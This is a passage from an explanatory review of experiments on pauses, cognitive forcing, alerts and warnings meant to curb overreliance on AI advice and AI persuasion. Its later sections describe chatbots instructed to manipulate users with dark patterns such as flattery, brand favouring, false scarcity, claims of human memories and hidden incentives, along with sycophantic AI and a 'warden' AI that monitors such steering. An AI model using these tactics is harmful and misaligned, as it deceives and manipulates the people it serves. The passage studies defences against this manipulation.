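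Argyle and colleagues also tested a conversation that was more like a reflection exercise. In this "motivational interview", a technique borrowed from counselling, GPT-4 offered no arguments. It asked people about their experiences and competing beliefs, and tried to help them persuade themselves. This was often the least effective approach, and it had no clear effect on views about immigration. Guided reflection without new arguments therefore did little to change minds, even when the guide favoured one side. But these people had not heard a persuasive case immediately beforehand, so the result can't show what happens when someone reflects on one.

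Researchers could test this by having a chatbot argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others, then asking a random half of each group to think the arguments over. If Petty and Cacioppo's model applies here, reflection should strengthen belief in any claim that was argued convincingly, true or false. If the result for news headlines carries over, reflection should weaken belief only in the false claims. A second survey a month later would show whether the people who had reflected kept their beliefs for longer.

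### Reasoning in defence of a side

People may also use deliberation to defend what they already think. In motivated reasoning, a person looks for ways to reach the conclusion she wants, and people who reason well may be better at finding them. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that such reasoning is common in politics, where changing your mind can set you against your own group. If he is right, asking people to think again would push partisans further apart.

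Bago and colleagues describe the main evidence for this view. People who are good with numbers are more divided along party lines on climate change and gun control than people who are not. Kahan and others varied whether information suited participants' politics, and this affected the judgements of highly numerate participants more than those of less numerate ones. But being good with numbers is a lasting trait that may go with following politics closely or knowing more of one's own side's arguments, so comparing more and less numerate people can't show what happens when the same person thinks for longer.

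The headline experiment could show this, because about 600 of its participants judged the same headlines both with and without time to deliberate. People were more willing to believe headlines that suited their party, but this bias was about the same in both answers. It changed by an estimated 0.004, with a margin of error from −0.16 to 0.17, while accuracy improved by 0.36 on the same scale. Other research that Bago and colleagues cite is consistent with this result, finding that people who score higher on tests of reflective thinking are better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever side the headlines favour. Like Kahan's evidence, this research compares different people, so it has the same weakness.

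The headline experiment is the stronger evidence, but it is narrow. Headlines offer little material for a defence, and most readers could dismiss the false ones without giving up anything they cared about. Motivated reasoning may matter more in a long argument about a subject close to someone's identity.

Where it does occur, it might even protect people from a persuasive chatbot, because they would think up objections to whatever the chatbot told them, whether it was right or wrong. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, any such resistance was too weak to stop people from moving towards the opposing view on average.

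Ruth's views on tap water aren't tied to her politics, but signing the contract would give her a motive to defend the chatbot's claims. That is another reason to ask her to reflect before she signs.

### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

All of these experiments asked people to think about questions that researchers had chosen. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested a reconsideration prompt on people who were writing their own replies on Twitter (now X). Over six weeks in early 2021, Twitter used an algorithm to pick out offensive English-language replies just before users posted them. It then showed half of the 219,052 users their draft again, asked whether they wanted to review it, and gave them buttons to post, edit or delete it. The other half saw no prompt.

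| What users did after the prompt | Share of prompted replies |
|---|---|
| Posted the reply unchanged | 69% |
| Chose to edit it | 22% |
| Deleted it | 9% |

The researchers examined 100 edited replies and judged only 37 of them less offensive than the original, 60 equally offensive and three more offensive. In 18 cases, the user had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. If the sample is typical, about 8 percent of all prompted replies became milder. Users deleted another 9 percent, so the prompt led to a milder reply or no reply about one time in six.

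Over the whole experiment, users who could receive the prompt posted 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies than the control group, an average of 5.8 each instead of 6.2. Their total number of replies did not fall. They also went on to write fewer offensive drafts. 13 percent fewer people wrote a fifth offensive draft than in the control group, so the prompt seems to have changed some habits as well as individual replies.

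The prompt had less effect the more often users saw it. They deleted 11 percent of replies the first time and a smaller share each time after that, and they became more likely to post replies unchanged. Katsaros and colleagues suggest changing the prompt's wording or design from time to time. They also note that some users may have needed less correcting because they had already begun to reconsider their replies before trying to post them.

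The researchers had hoped that people would regret fewer posts and so delete fewer of them later, but deletions did not change. This is weak evidence either way, because the prompt prevented an average of only 0.4 offensive replies per user. Even if users would later have deleted all of those replies, the drop in deletions would have been about the size of the study's standard error, too small to detect reliably.

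The experiment also cannot show that the pause itself made the difference. The prompt interrupted people, but it also told them that Twitter had singled out their reply. Some may have calmed down, while others may have realised how they sounded or worried about being punished. Comparing the prompt with a short, unexplained delay would help to separate these explanations, but Twitter tested only one version of the prompt against no prompt. Twitter also paid for the research and employed all three researchers when they did it.

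The prompt was selective mainly because the algorithm flagged few harmless replies. Before the experiment, human reviewers judged 95 percent of a sample of flagged replies to be toxic. A similar safeguard against AI persuasion would have to recognise a misleading claim before interrupting the user. If it could do that, it could tell Ruth which claim was wrong instead of asking her to think again. If it couldn't, it would interrupt good advice as often as bad and rely on her to tell the difference.

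## Pauses and required reasoning before accepting AI advice

Twitter's prompt asked people to reconsider their own words, but people who get advice from an AI have to judge reasoning that isn't theirs. They often accept it without much thought. Designers first hoped that explanations would help people notice bad reasoning, but in some experiments people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. The main alternative is cognitive forcing. Doctors were already using it to reduce diagnostic errors, through checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

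### The first test of cognitive forcing

Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 American online workers. For each meal, participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it with estimates of flavour and carbohydrate. For a quarter of the meals, the researchers made the AI overlook the main source of carbohydrate, so its suggestion was wrong.

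Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. The three forcing designs made others do one of the following:

- click a button to see the suggestion
- answer first, then see the suggestion and revise their answer if they wished
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

The researchers found no significant differences between the three designs, so the table combines them.

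| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: participant followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: participant made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| All meals: participant chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, the share who followed a wrong suggestion fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

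Forcing also made almost no difference across all the meals together. The averages suggest why. If *x* is the share of correct choices when the AI was right, then

0.75*x* + 0.25 × (share correct when the AI was wrong) = share correct on all meals

With immediate advice, *x* comes to about 72 percent, and with forcing to about 67 percent. Forcing seems to have made people benefit less from good advice. The five-point loss is too small to be certain of, but because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the loss cancels most of the 19-point gain on meals where the AI was wrong. On these rough figures, the same designs would make people less accurate overall if the AI were right more than about 79 percent of the time. They could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

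The paper is also known for finding that people dislike the designs that help them most. On average, the dislike was mild. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. The main evidence is a correlation between liking and trusting the system less and doing better on the meals where the AI was wrong. This may be partly because people who catch an AI making mistakes stop trusting it.

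Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. They concluded that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, and only that group improved significantly on the full decision. But on the narrower task of finding the main source of carbohydrate, correct choices rose by 21 points in that group and by 17 points among the rest. The evidence that forcing widens the gap between the groups is therefore weaker than the conclusion suggests.

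### Pausing only when trust is high

If adding friction for everyone on every question makes people lose out on good advice, a system could add it only when someone seems likely to accept bad advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tried this by tracking how much people trusted the AI. In its experiments, each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

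Trust strongly predicted whether people followed the AI's advice. In a version with doctors diagnosing patients, doctors with high trust switched to the AI's diagnosis in 26 percent of cases where it was wrong and differed from their own, compared with 8 percent for those with lower trust. But doctors with low trust rejected 68 percent of correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40 percent when trust was higher.

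The researchers tested pauses on school-level science questions with two options each, assigning about 30 people to each condition. The AI was right 71 percent of the time. When someone's trust was above 8, the system showed the AI's answer, asked the person to consider it carefully and locked the final choice for ten seconds. This reduced overreliance, lowered the total of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected advice, and made final answers more accurate, so people were not just rejecting more advice, right or wrong. The meal experiment did not clearly achieve this kind of selective protection.

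When someone's trust was below 5, the system instead showed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before giving its answer. Srinivasan and Thomason hoped the pause would stop people from dismissing good advice, but it did not reduce inappropriate reliance or make answers more accurate.

The difference may arise because people who pause after seeing advice can examine it, while people still waiting for it cannot. But the two pauses also applied at different levels of trust, and only one came with a request to think carefully. The experiment therefore can't show whether the timing made the difference, or whether a ten-second pause would have worked without the request. It also had no group that paused every time, so it doesn't show whether pausing only at high trust was better than always pausing.

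The researchers did make that comparison for counter-explanations, which are short texts giving reasons why the AI might be wrong. When people with high trust saw them, overreliance fell by 10 to 23 percent, depending on the task. Showing them every time helped less, and with an overconfident AI it left people with high trust worse off than showing none. In a further test with a real language model and 60 people, overreliance at high trust fell from 56 to 42 percent. Because counter-explanations give people new information, these results aren't evidence about pauses.

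Outside an experiment, a company would struggle to know when to add a pause. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict trust from each person's past interactions instead of asking them, and their best methods scored only about 0.5 at detecting very high or very low trust, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their participants also learned after every question whether the AI had been right. Ruth doesn't learn this when a chatbot explains her tap water, so her trust may grow with each answer that merely sounds right. A company that could measure her trust could also use that information to choose when to sell her something, and the researchers warn against using such measurements to manipulate people.

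A delay before the answer may make an AI seem wiser. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, 240 people used a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. Those who waited two seconds rated its answers less thoughtful and useful than those who waited longer did. People often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though some found the long waits frustrating. The delay did not noticeably change how they used the chatbot. Still, if Ruth's chatbot paused before answering, she might respect its claims about her water more.

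### When more time does not help

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) reports a case where people took longer and relied more on bad advice, although designers often treat extra time as a sign of more careful thought. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in images of virtual creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong for 12 of the 40 images. Johnson told the low-stakes group that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus. The high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening, stood to lose £4.50 and had to be more accurate to keep the bonus. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

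With AI advice, the high-stakes group took 0.44 standard deviations longer over each diagnosis. They were no more accurate overall and accepted more of the AI's mistakes, a small to medium effect (*r* = 0.27). Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgement or wanted to share the responsibility.

Thinking for longer seems to have stopped helping people when the stakes were high, rather than making them more gullible. In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a correct answer when the AI disagreed (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the high-stakes group, that ratio was multiplied by 0.32, which brought it to about 1, meaning almost no association. Participants also chose how long to take, so harder images may have caused both the slow answers and the mistakes. The two groups rated the task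 as equally important despite behaving differently, which makes it less clear what the higher stakes changed.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of presenting GPT-4o's advice to 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. One group saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the answer, and another saw highlights on words the model was unsure of. A third got guidance without a direct answer, so they had to work out the conclusion themselves.

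These designs tended to reduce overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. The guidance without an answer was the slowest design, and people took significantly longer with it. It helped them keep their own correct answers but did not generally improve their choice of when to follow the AI. Only the disclaimer improved that choice, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they had chosen well. There were only two questions of each type, so the ranking of the designs may not hold elsewhere.

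Answering before seeing the AI's answer may not help people notice that the AI has become unreliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which 48 physicians used a system whose reliability declined over four rounds. Half of them made their own assessment before seeing the AI's recommendation. Afterwards, only three of the 24 physicians in each group mentioned the decline. When asked directly about changes in the system, eight of those who had judged first said they had noticed it, compared with ten of the others. The groups were small, but there was no sign that judging first helped. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that cognitive forcing can even make people more inclined to defer to automated advice.

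### Required thinking compared with an equal delay

A forcing design usually takes time, so any benefit could come from the delay or from the thinking it requires. To separate the two, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people in *Who Thinks First?* to write an essay on the four-day working week using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start.

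A third group began with a chatbot that coached them without writing text for them. They got access to the ordinary chatbot once a language model judged that their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. Each person in a fourth group was paired with someone in the third and was due to get the ordinary chatbot after the same number of minutes as that person, regardless of what their own draft contained.

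Many people in the fourth group did not use the delay to develop an argument. Of the 60 whose chatbot unlocked before they finished, 38 had not written a position with a supporting argument, and 16 of those had written nothing. Ruth could easily spend a waiting period the same way.

The delay still reduced copying. Text taken word for word from the AI made up 47 percent of the average essay when people had the ordinary chatbot from the start, compared with 27 percent in the group that had to write an argument first and 25 percent in the group that only had to wait. Requiring an argument therefore did not reduce copying further, though the coaching chatbot may have contributed to the drop in both groups.

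Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages for errors, without AI help. The people who had been required to write an argument finished faster than those who had only waited. They were about equally good at spotting flawed passages but better at identifying the kind of error. Across all the groups, people correctly identified only 49 percent of the flawed passages. Required thinking had some benefits that a delay alone did not, but it didn't clearly improve error detection. The comparison is imperfect because Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later, and a software fault prevented 14 of its members from getting their scheduled unlock.

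The topic people must consider in a forcing design may matter more than the time it takes. In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues reported an experiment in which 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

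Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Combining them with "what if" questions appeared ineffective or even harmful. Yet people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. People misjudged what worked, as they also did with Isler and Yilmaz's instruction to use reason.

Withholding part of an explanation can also make people do some of the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies in which partial explanations reduced overreliance on AI. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar.

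If Ruth had to write down what the chatbot's advice assumed, she might notice that it had treated a chalky taste as a sign of danger. Asking her what would happen if she chose a different filter wouldn't prompt her to examine that assumption. But even after noticing it, she would still need to know, or find out, that chalky water is usually just hard water.

### Six frictions in a chatbot

Most of the experiments so far tested friction at one or two points in a task. Chen and Gero added it to every exchange with a chatbot in a study of 24 people, published in August 2026. The table compares their six designs with an ordinary chatbot, which scored 2 out of 5 for people's sense of owning their text. It shows how much each design raised that score and whether people remembered the text better afterwards.

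| Design | Rule | Rise in ownership | Better recall of the text? | Better at recognising their own sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 | Yes | No clear gain |
| Less is More | Each reply is one sentence | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
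| Timer Lockout | The reply is visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Yes | No clear gain |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Hold Reveal | The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 | Yes | No clear gain |

User Echo, the design closest to the forcing design in which people answer before seeing advice, helped memory the least. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea at the start, but the chatbot then gave them finished text they could adopt without much further thought. The two designs that helped on both memory tests never provided a complete answer, so people had to put one together themselves.

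A greater sense of ownership may not protect people from AI influence. People who feel that a text is theirs may have thought harder about it, but if a chatbot supplied the argument, that feeling could also make them more attached to the argument. The study didn't measure whether the writers' opinions changed.

The drawbacks were clearer. People took an average of 3.15 minutes per task with the ordinary chatbot and 3.41 minutes longer with Think Multiplier. On average, every design took longer than writing without AI, so the friction removed the time saving that is a large part of a chatbot's appeal. Some people cheated. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach the 20-word minimum, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

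Chen and Gero had also considered hiding each reply until after a long wait. The idea came from Forest, an app in which users grow a virtual tree by staying focused. Chen and Gero dropped it because people usually talk to chatbots in many short exchanges, and a long wait at each one seemed disproportionate and likely to feel like a punishment. They thought such delays made more sense in apps meant to discourage people from using something, whereas they wanted people to keep using the chatbot but stay involved.

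They made this decision while designing the study and never tested long delays on participants, so the decision is not evidence that long delays fail. It also has little bearing on a waiting period before signing a contract. Ruth might find an hour's wait for every reply about her water unbearable, but a single three-day wait before committing £960 quite reasonable.

### People who reject friction

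Friction can't protect people who refuse to use it, and *Drag or Traction* raises the concern that these are the people who need it most. In that study, six designers brainstormed with an AI whose output appeared normally, with every second word hidden, one word at a time, or as a cryptic metaphor. Four found ways to use at least some of the obstacles, such as picking keywords out of the broken text or coming up with their own ideas while they waited.

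The other two saw only an obstacle. The designer who had copied the AI's output word for word said, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on." The second managed at first but gave up on the metaphors. Everyone got the metaphors last, so fatigue may have contributed.

The much larger meal experiment offers some support for the worry, but not for the idea that people reject friction because they dislike thinking. When participants saw the AI's advice immediately, those who enjoy mental effort followed 77 percent of its wrong ingredient choices, compared with 50 percent for the others. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice, which may be because they prefer to decide for themselves when to think. The other participants' ratings did not clearly change.

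*Drag or Traction* proposes four ways to make friction more acceptable:

- Let users choose between modes, such as exploring ideas, working efficiently or checking an answer.
- Explain what the friction is for, so that it doesn't look like a fault.
- Share the work, for instance by having the AI offer several readings of its own metaphor.
- Let users turn the friction off, because people abandon tools that trap them.

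The paper acknowledges that an easy exit may defeat the purpose of the friction. Chen and Gero also favour friction that users can switch on and off. They point to ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, which guides students through problems step by step instead of just giving them answers.

These proposals are sensible for brainstorming and studying, where users want to do well and are themselves worse off if they take a shortcut. They protect less well against persuasion. Once the chatbot has convinced Ruth that her water is unsafe, an explanation of the pause might make her more patient, but a "skip" button would let her sign immediately. The company selling the filter would also have a strong incentive to make the button easy to find.

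One compromise would be to let people choose friction in advance and make it slow to remove. Before shopping, Ruth could set her account to delay any contract above £200 by three days, and any change to that setting would take effect only after a day. The newspaper readers studied by Miller and colleagues seem to have foreseen their own inertia, so some people may also foresee that they are easily persuaded, but those who don't would remain unprotected.

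### Advice with no right answer

In most of these experiments, the questions had right answers that the researchers knew, such as whether a potato has more carbohydrate than a tomato, or whether a creature made of blocks has an invented disease. The researchers could therefore measure overreliance, and participants had a chance of finding the AI's mistakes by looking at the plate or the X-ray again.

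The results therefore apply best to Ruth's belief that her water is unsafe, which is true or false, although she can't tell which by looking at the water. They apply much less to whether she should want a filter more than a weekend away. If a pause makes her change her mind, it may have protected her from unwanted influence or led her to give up a purchase she would have enjoyed for years.

The essay experiment is a partial exception, because there is no correct opinion about the four-day week. Su and colleagues used software to compare the meaning of the essays, including a set written entirely by AI. On the main dimension of difference between the essays, those by people who used the ordinary chatbot were about 26 percent of the way from the average unaided essay to the average AI essay. The figure was about 8 percent for people who had to write an argument first and 14 percent for people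 who only had to wait.

This suggests that friction can keep more of people's own thinking in what they write. But diverging from the AI doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because a writer might have been glad to adopt a better argument. The experiment also didn't measure whether people still agreed with their essays a month later.

Answering before seeing advice could be more useful for preferences than it was for spotting a failing diagnostic system. If Ruth had written down what she most wanted to spend £960 on before she opened the chatbot, she could have compared the weekend away with her new enthusiasm for a filter. This wouldn't prove that her first preference was better, but it would show her that the conversation had changed it. Researchers could test this by having a random half of shoppers record their plans first and asking everyone some months later whether they were happy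 with what they had bought. They would also need to vary the chatbot's aims, since the AIs in these experiments mostly gave bad advice by mistake, and forced reflection may work differently against one that is trying to manipulate people.

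## Alerts and warnings during a manipulative conversation

In 2026, three research teams tested safeguards against chatbots instructed to steer people. The best version of each reduced the steering, in one case by more than three-quarters. All three safeguards gave people information about what the chatbot was doing or might do, and there is little sign that delay or extra effort caused the reductions.

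### Alerts at the moment of steering

For *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. At ten fixed points, the researchers instructed the chatbot to use a "dark pattern", a manipulative design or technique. Each time, the chatbot flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in a topic the user hadn't raised, or encouraged something harmful, such as showing client names in the presentation.

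After each dark pattern, participants made a choice. For example, the chatbot described one Paris hotel in a few glowing sentences and a nearby one in a single flat sentence. The favoured hotel had a lower Google rating and a higher price, and participants could check both. Compliance here means choosing what the chatbot favoured. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups.

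| Group | What participants saw or did | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Only the chatbot | 71.7% |
| Briefing | Read descriptions of the five dark patterns before starting | 60.0% |
| Briefing with exercise | Read the descriptions and wrote a manipulative message of their own | 59.3% |
| Alert | Saw a cartoon dog bark when software detected a dark pattern, with the suspected type and a question to think about; could dismiss it | 53.7% |
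| Alert with required response | Saw the same kind of alert, but had to type a reply before continuing | 63.0% |

The dismissible alert was a reconsideration prompt, and requiring a response turned it into cognitive forcing. Only the dismissible alert clearly reduced compliance compared with no protection. Of the people who saw it, 13 percent chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the unprotected group. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that requiring a response would protect people best, because cognitive forcing had reduced overreliance on ordinary AI advice.

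### What groups of 30 can show

It is tempting to conclude that having to write a reply made the alert less effective. Compliance was 9.3 points higher with the required response, but a difference of that size could be chance. The margin of error for a difference between two group averages is roughly

1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where *s* is the standard deviation of compliance within a group and *n* is the number of people in it. The standard deviations were 20.9 and 19.0 points, so the margin is about 10 points. The true difference could be anywhere from 19 points in favour of the dismissible alert to 1 point in favour of the required response.

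The comparison with no protection is just as uncertain. The alert with a required response may have cut compliance by 18 points, as the dismissible alert appeared to, or not at all. Only one alert had a statistically significant effect, but that doesn't show that the two alerts differ. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9-point difference, the researchers would have needed more than 70 people in each group. The briefings may also work nearly as well as the dismissible alert, since compliance was only about 6 points higher with them.

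If requiring a written response did make the alerts less effective, fatigue may be one reason. The software raised about 13 alerts in 28 chatbot replies, so people in that group had to stop and write after nearly half of them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest two other explanations, though they measured neither. Writing may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, or people may have talked themselves into accepting the recommendation.

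### Resisting without reporting manipulation

Participants could click a small flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80 percent never flagged any of the manipulative messages. People with the dismissible alert flagged 4.3 percent of the manipulative messages on average, compared with 3.7 percent in the unprotected group. Although they had resisted more of the steering, they gave slightly lower ratings than the unprotected group when asked afterwards how present manipulation had been.

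Several things could explain this. Flagging was optional, and someone who has just seen the dog bark at a message has little reason to report it again. The people who saw alerts also hadn't been told what counted as a dark pattern. Or they may have acted on the alert without forming any view of the chatbot. For example, someone who sees a warning about brand bias can look up the other hotel, notice that it is cheaper and move on.

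A less flattering explanation is that people simply followed the dog's cue. They can take an alert right after a recommendation as a hint to reject it, without seeing anything wrong for themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest rise in flagging.

People who noticed a dark pattern didn't necessarily resist it, either. Participants flagged claims of human memories most often, 14 percent of the time, but still accepted 73 percent of the accompanying suggestions. They flagged flattery only 4 percent of the time and accepted 77 percent of the suggestions that followed it.

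Lower compliance with the chatbot's suggestions doesn't always mean better decisions. The hotel choice had a clearly worse option, but many of the other choices did not. A museum, for example, can be worth visiting even if the chatbot flatters you before recommending it. The choices also had no real consequences, since nobody paid for the hotel.

### A warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a much simpler approach in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before talking with a persuasive chatbot, some participants read four sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate".

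In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's view, or in a random direction if the person was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 48 percent (margin of error 37 to 60 percent).

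The effect looks smaller when measured in points. People without a warning shifted by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points, which implies a reduction of only a quarter. The averages weight the experiments and topics differently, and the chatbots were much more persuasive on some topics than others, so "about half" is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

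Some participants in the Grok experiment also learned which side the chatbot was instructed to argue for. This had no detectable additional effect. The general warning reduced belief shift by 3.2 points, and the warning that named the side reduced it by 3.5. But the margin of error on the difference is about three points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the general warning, so naming the side might still help somewhat.

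The warning may have added little because a chatbot that argues openly reveals its side in its first reply. Ruth's shopping chatbot could seem neutral while earning a commission on every filter sold, so a warning about its aim might help her more.

Trust in AI in general fell by 0.8 points out of 100 with the warning, well within the margin of error. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was somewhat targeted. However, people who still trust AI in general can dismiss a good argument because they have just read a warning.

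A similar warning did little against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than the others did, but were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the margin of error includes a fall of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people thought they were.

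In the political experiments, people who resisted the chatbot kept the opinion they already had, but in the experiment on flattery, resisting meant giving up a flattering view of their own behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warning banner did not change that feeling. If Ruth's chatbot praises her for taking her family's health seriously, a general warning may not make the praise less effective.

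### Naming the tactic and the hidden incentive

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave people much more detail. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on topics such as overwork, data privacy or paid services for meeting people. The chatbot secretly tried to steer everyone towards a harmful goal, using tactics such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. About half had an interface called DISARM to help them, which combined required and optional parts.

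| Part of DISARM | What it did | Required or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | After the chatbot's third reply, said that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in that reply | Required; it interrupted the conversation |
| Tutorial | Showed how to use the other parts | Required, once |
| Tags | Labelled each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure | Always visible, but people could ignore them |
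| Scan | Highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained the hidden incentive it might serve | Optional; opened with a click |
| Summary | Counted the tactics and incentives used so far | Optional during the conversation; shown in full at the end |

After interviewing 12 people who had tried an early version of the design, Smith and colleagues chose to put almost all the friction at one moment. Most of the people interviewed wanted to carry on without repeated interruptions, and they rarely used a permanent side panel that listed every tactic.

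People's beliefs shifted towards the chatbot's goal by 15.3 points out of 100 without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent reduction. People with DISARM also rated their intention to follow the advice lower, at 3.2 out of 7 compared with 4.2. People's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, so DISARM did not make them generally doubtful.

DISARM users rarely questioned the chatbot's motives, doing so in fewer than 5 percent of their messages. They disputed what it had said in 28 percent, and in 40 percent they went along with it or gave a short reply without pushing back. Users who pushed back less tended to shift more, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

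Three features of the experiment probably made DISARM look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. The chatbot had explicit instructions to manipulate people, and Smith and colleagues chose topics on which an earlier experiment had found large shifts. DISARM also had direct access to the tactic and incentive that the chatbot chose before writing each reply, and displayed them. The researchers tested all of DISARM's parts together, so it's not clear which ones mattered. The required notice might account for much of the effect, since a general warning reduced belief shift in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand.

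### Time, effort or information

The safeguards differed in how much they delayed people, what they required and what they disclosed.

| Safeguard | Delay | Required effort | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watchdog, dismissible alert | A short interruption at each alert | Dismissing it | The suspected dark pattern and a question about it | Compliance 18 points lower |
| AI Watchdog, required response | Longer, since people had to type | A written reply | The same kind of alert | Compliance 9 points lower, which could be chance |
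| Warning by Orchinik and Rand | The time it takes to read four sentences | None beyond reading | Chatbots can have instructions to persuade | Belief shift 48% smaller |
| DISARM | One interruption and a tutorial | Completing the tutorial | Specific tactics and hidden incentives | Belief shift 78% smaller |

None of these researchers tested an equally long pause without the information, so the interruption itself may have helped. But the information is the likelier explanation, because the warning before the political conversations takes only seconds to read, and delays of 10 and 20 seconds had no measurable effect in Isler and Yilmaz's reasoning experiment. Only AI Watchdog varied the required effort while keeping the type of information the same, and it found no sign that extra effort helped.

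The percentages can't be used to rank the safeguards. Without persuasion, belief shift is close to zero, but people would accept some suggestions even from an honest chatbot. Suppose they would have accepted 40 percent of the suggestions in *AI Watchdog* without manipulation. Then the dark patterns raised compliance by about 32 points, and the dismissible alert removed 18 of those, or 57 percent of the manipulation's effect. The experiment had no honest chatbot for comparison, so the true figure is unknown.

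All three experiments measured the results in the same session. None tested whether people still resisted the chatbot's arguments a week later, or whether they remembered the arguments and forgot the warning.

### Whether good advice still gets through

None of the main results shows that alerts or warnings reduce harmful influence without also reducing helpful influence. Smith and colleagues tested only a harmful chatbot. Orchinik and Rand chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they say researchers still need to test whether such warnings preserve the benefits of accurate AI.

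*AI Watchdog* came close to testing whether alerts protect people selectively. Its participants also made some choices after ordinary, helpful messages, but the compliance figures leave those choices out. If the alerts reduced acceptance of helpful suggestions too, they had made people generally reluctant. If they didn't, that would be evidence of selective protection.

The best evidence comes from a fourth experiment, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), in which 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. The AI secretly pushed for a bad choice in two of the decisions and was honest in the other two. For some participants, a second AI, called a warden, read the conversation and sent them private advice when it detected signs of manipulation. The manipulative AI succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without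 a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one.

The warden also reduced the honest AI's success by 8.6 percentage points, though the size of this reduction is uncertain with only 120 participants. In the hiring task, it sometimes mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated advice to seek the highest expected return as suspicious and encouraged some people's existing wish to avoid the worst case. Still, it blocked about four times as much bad influence as good.

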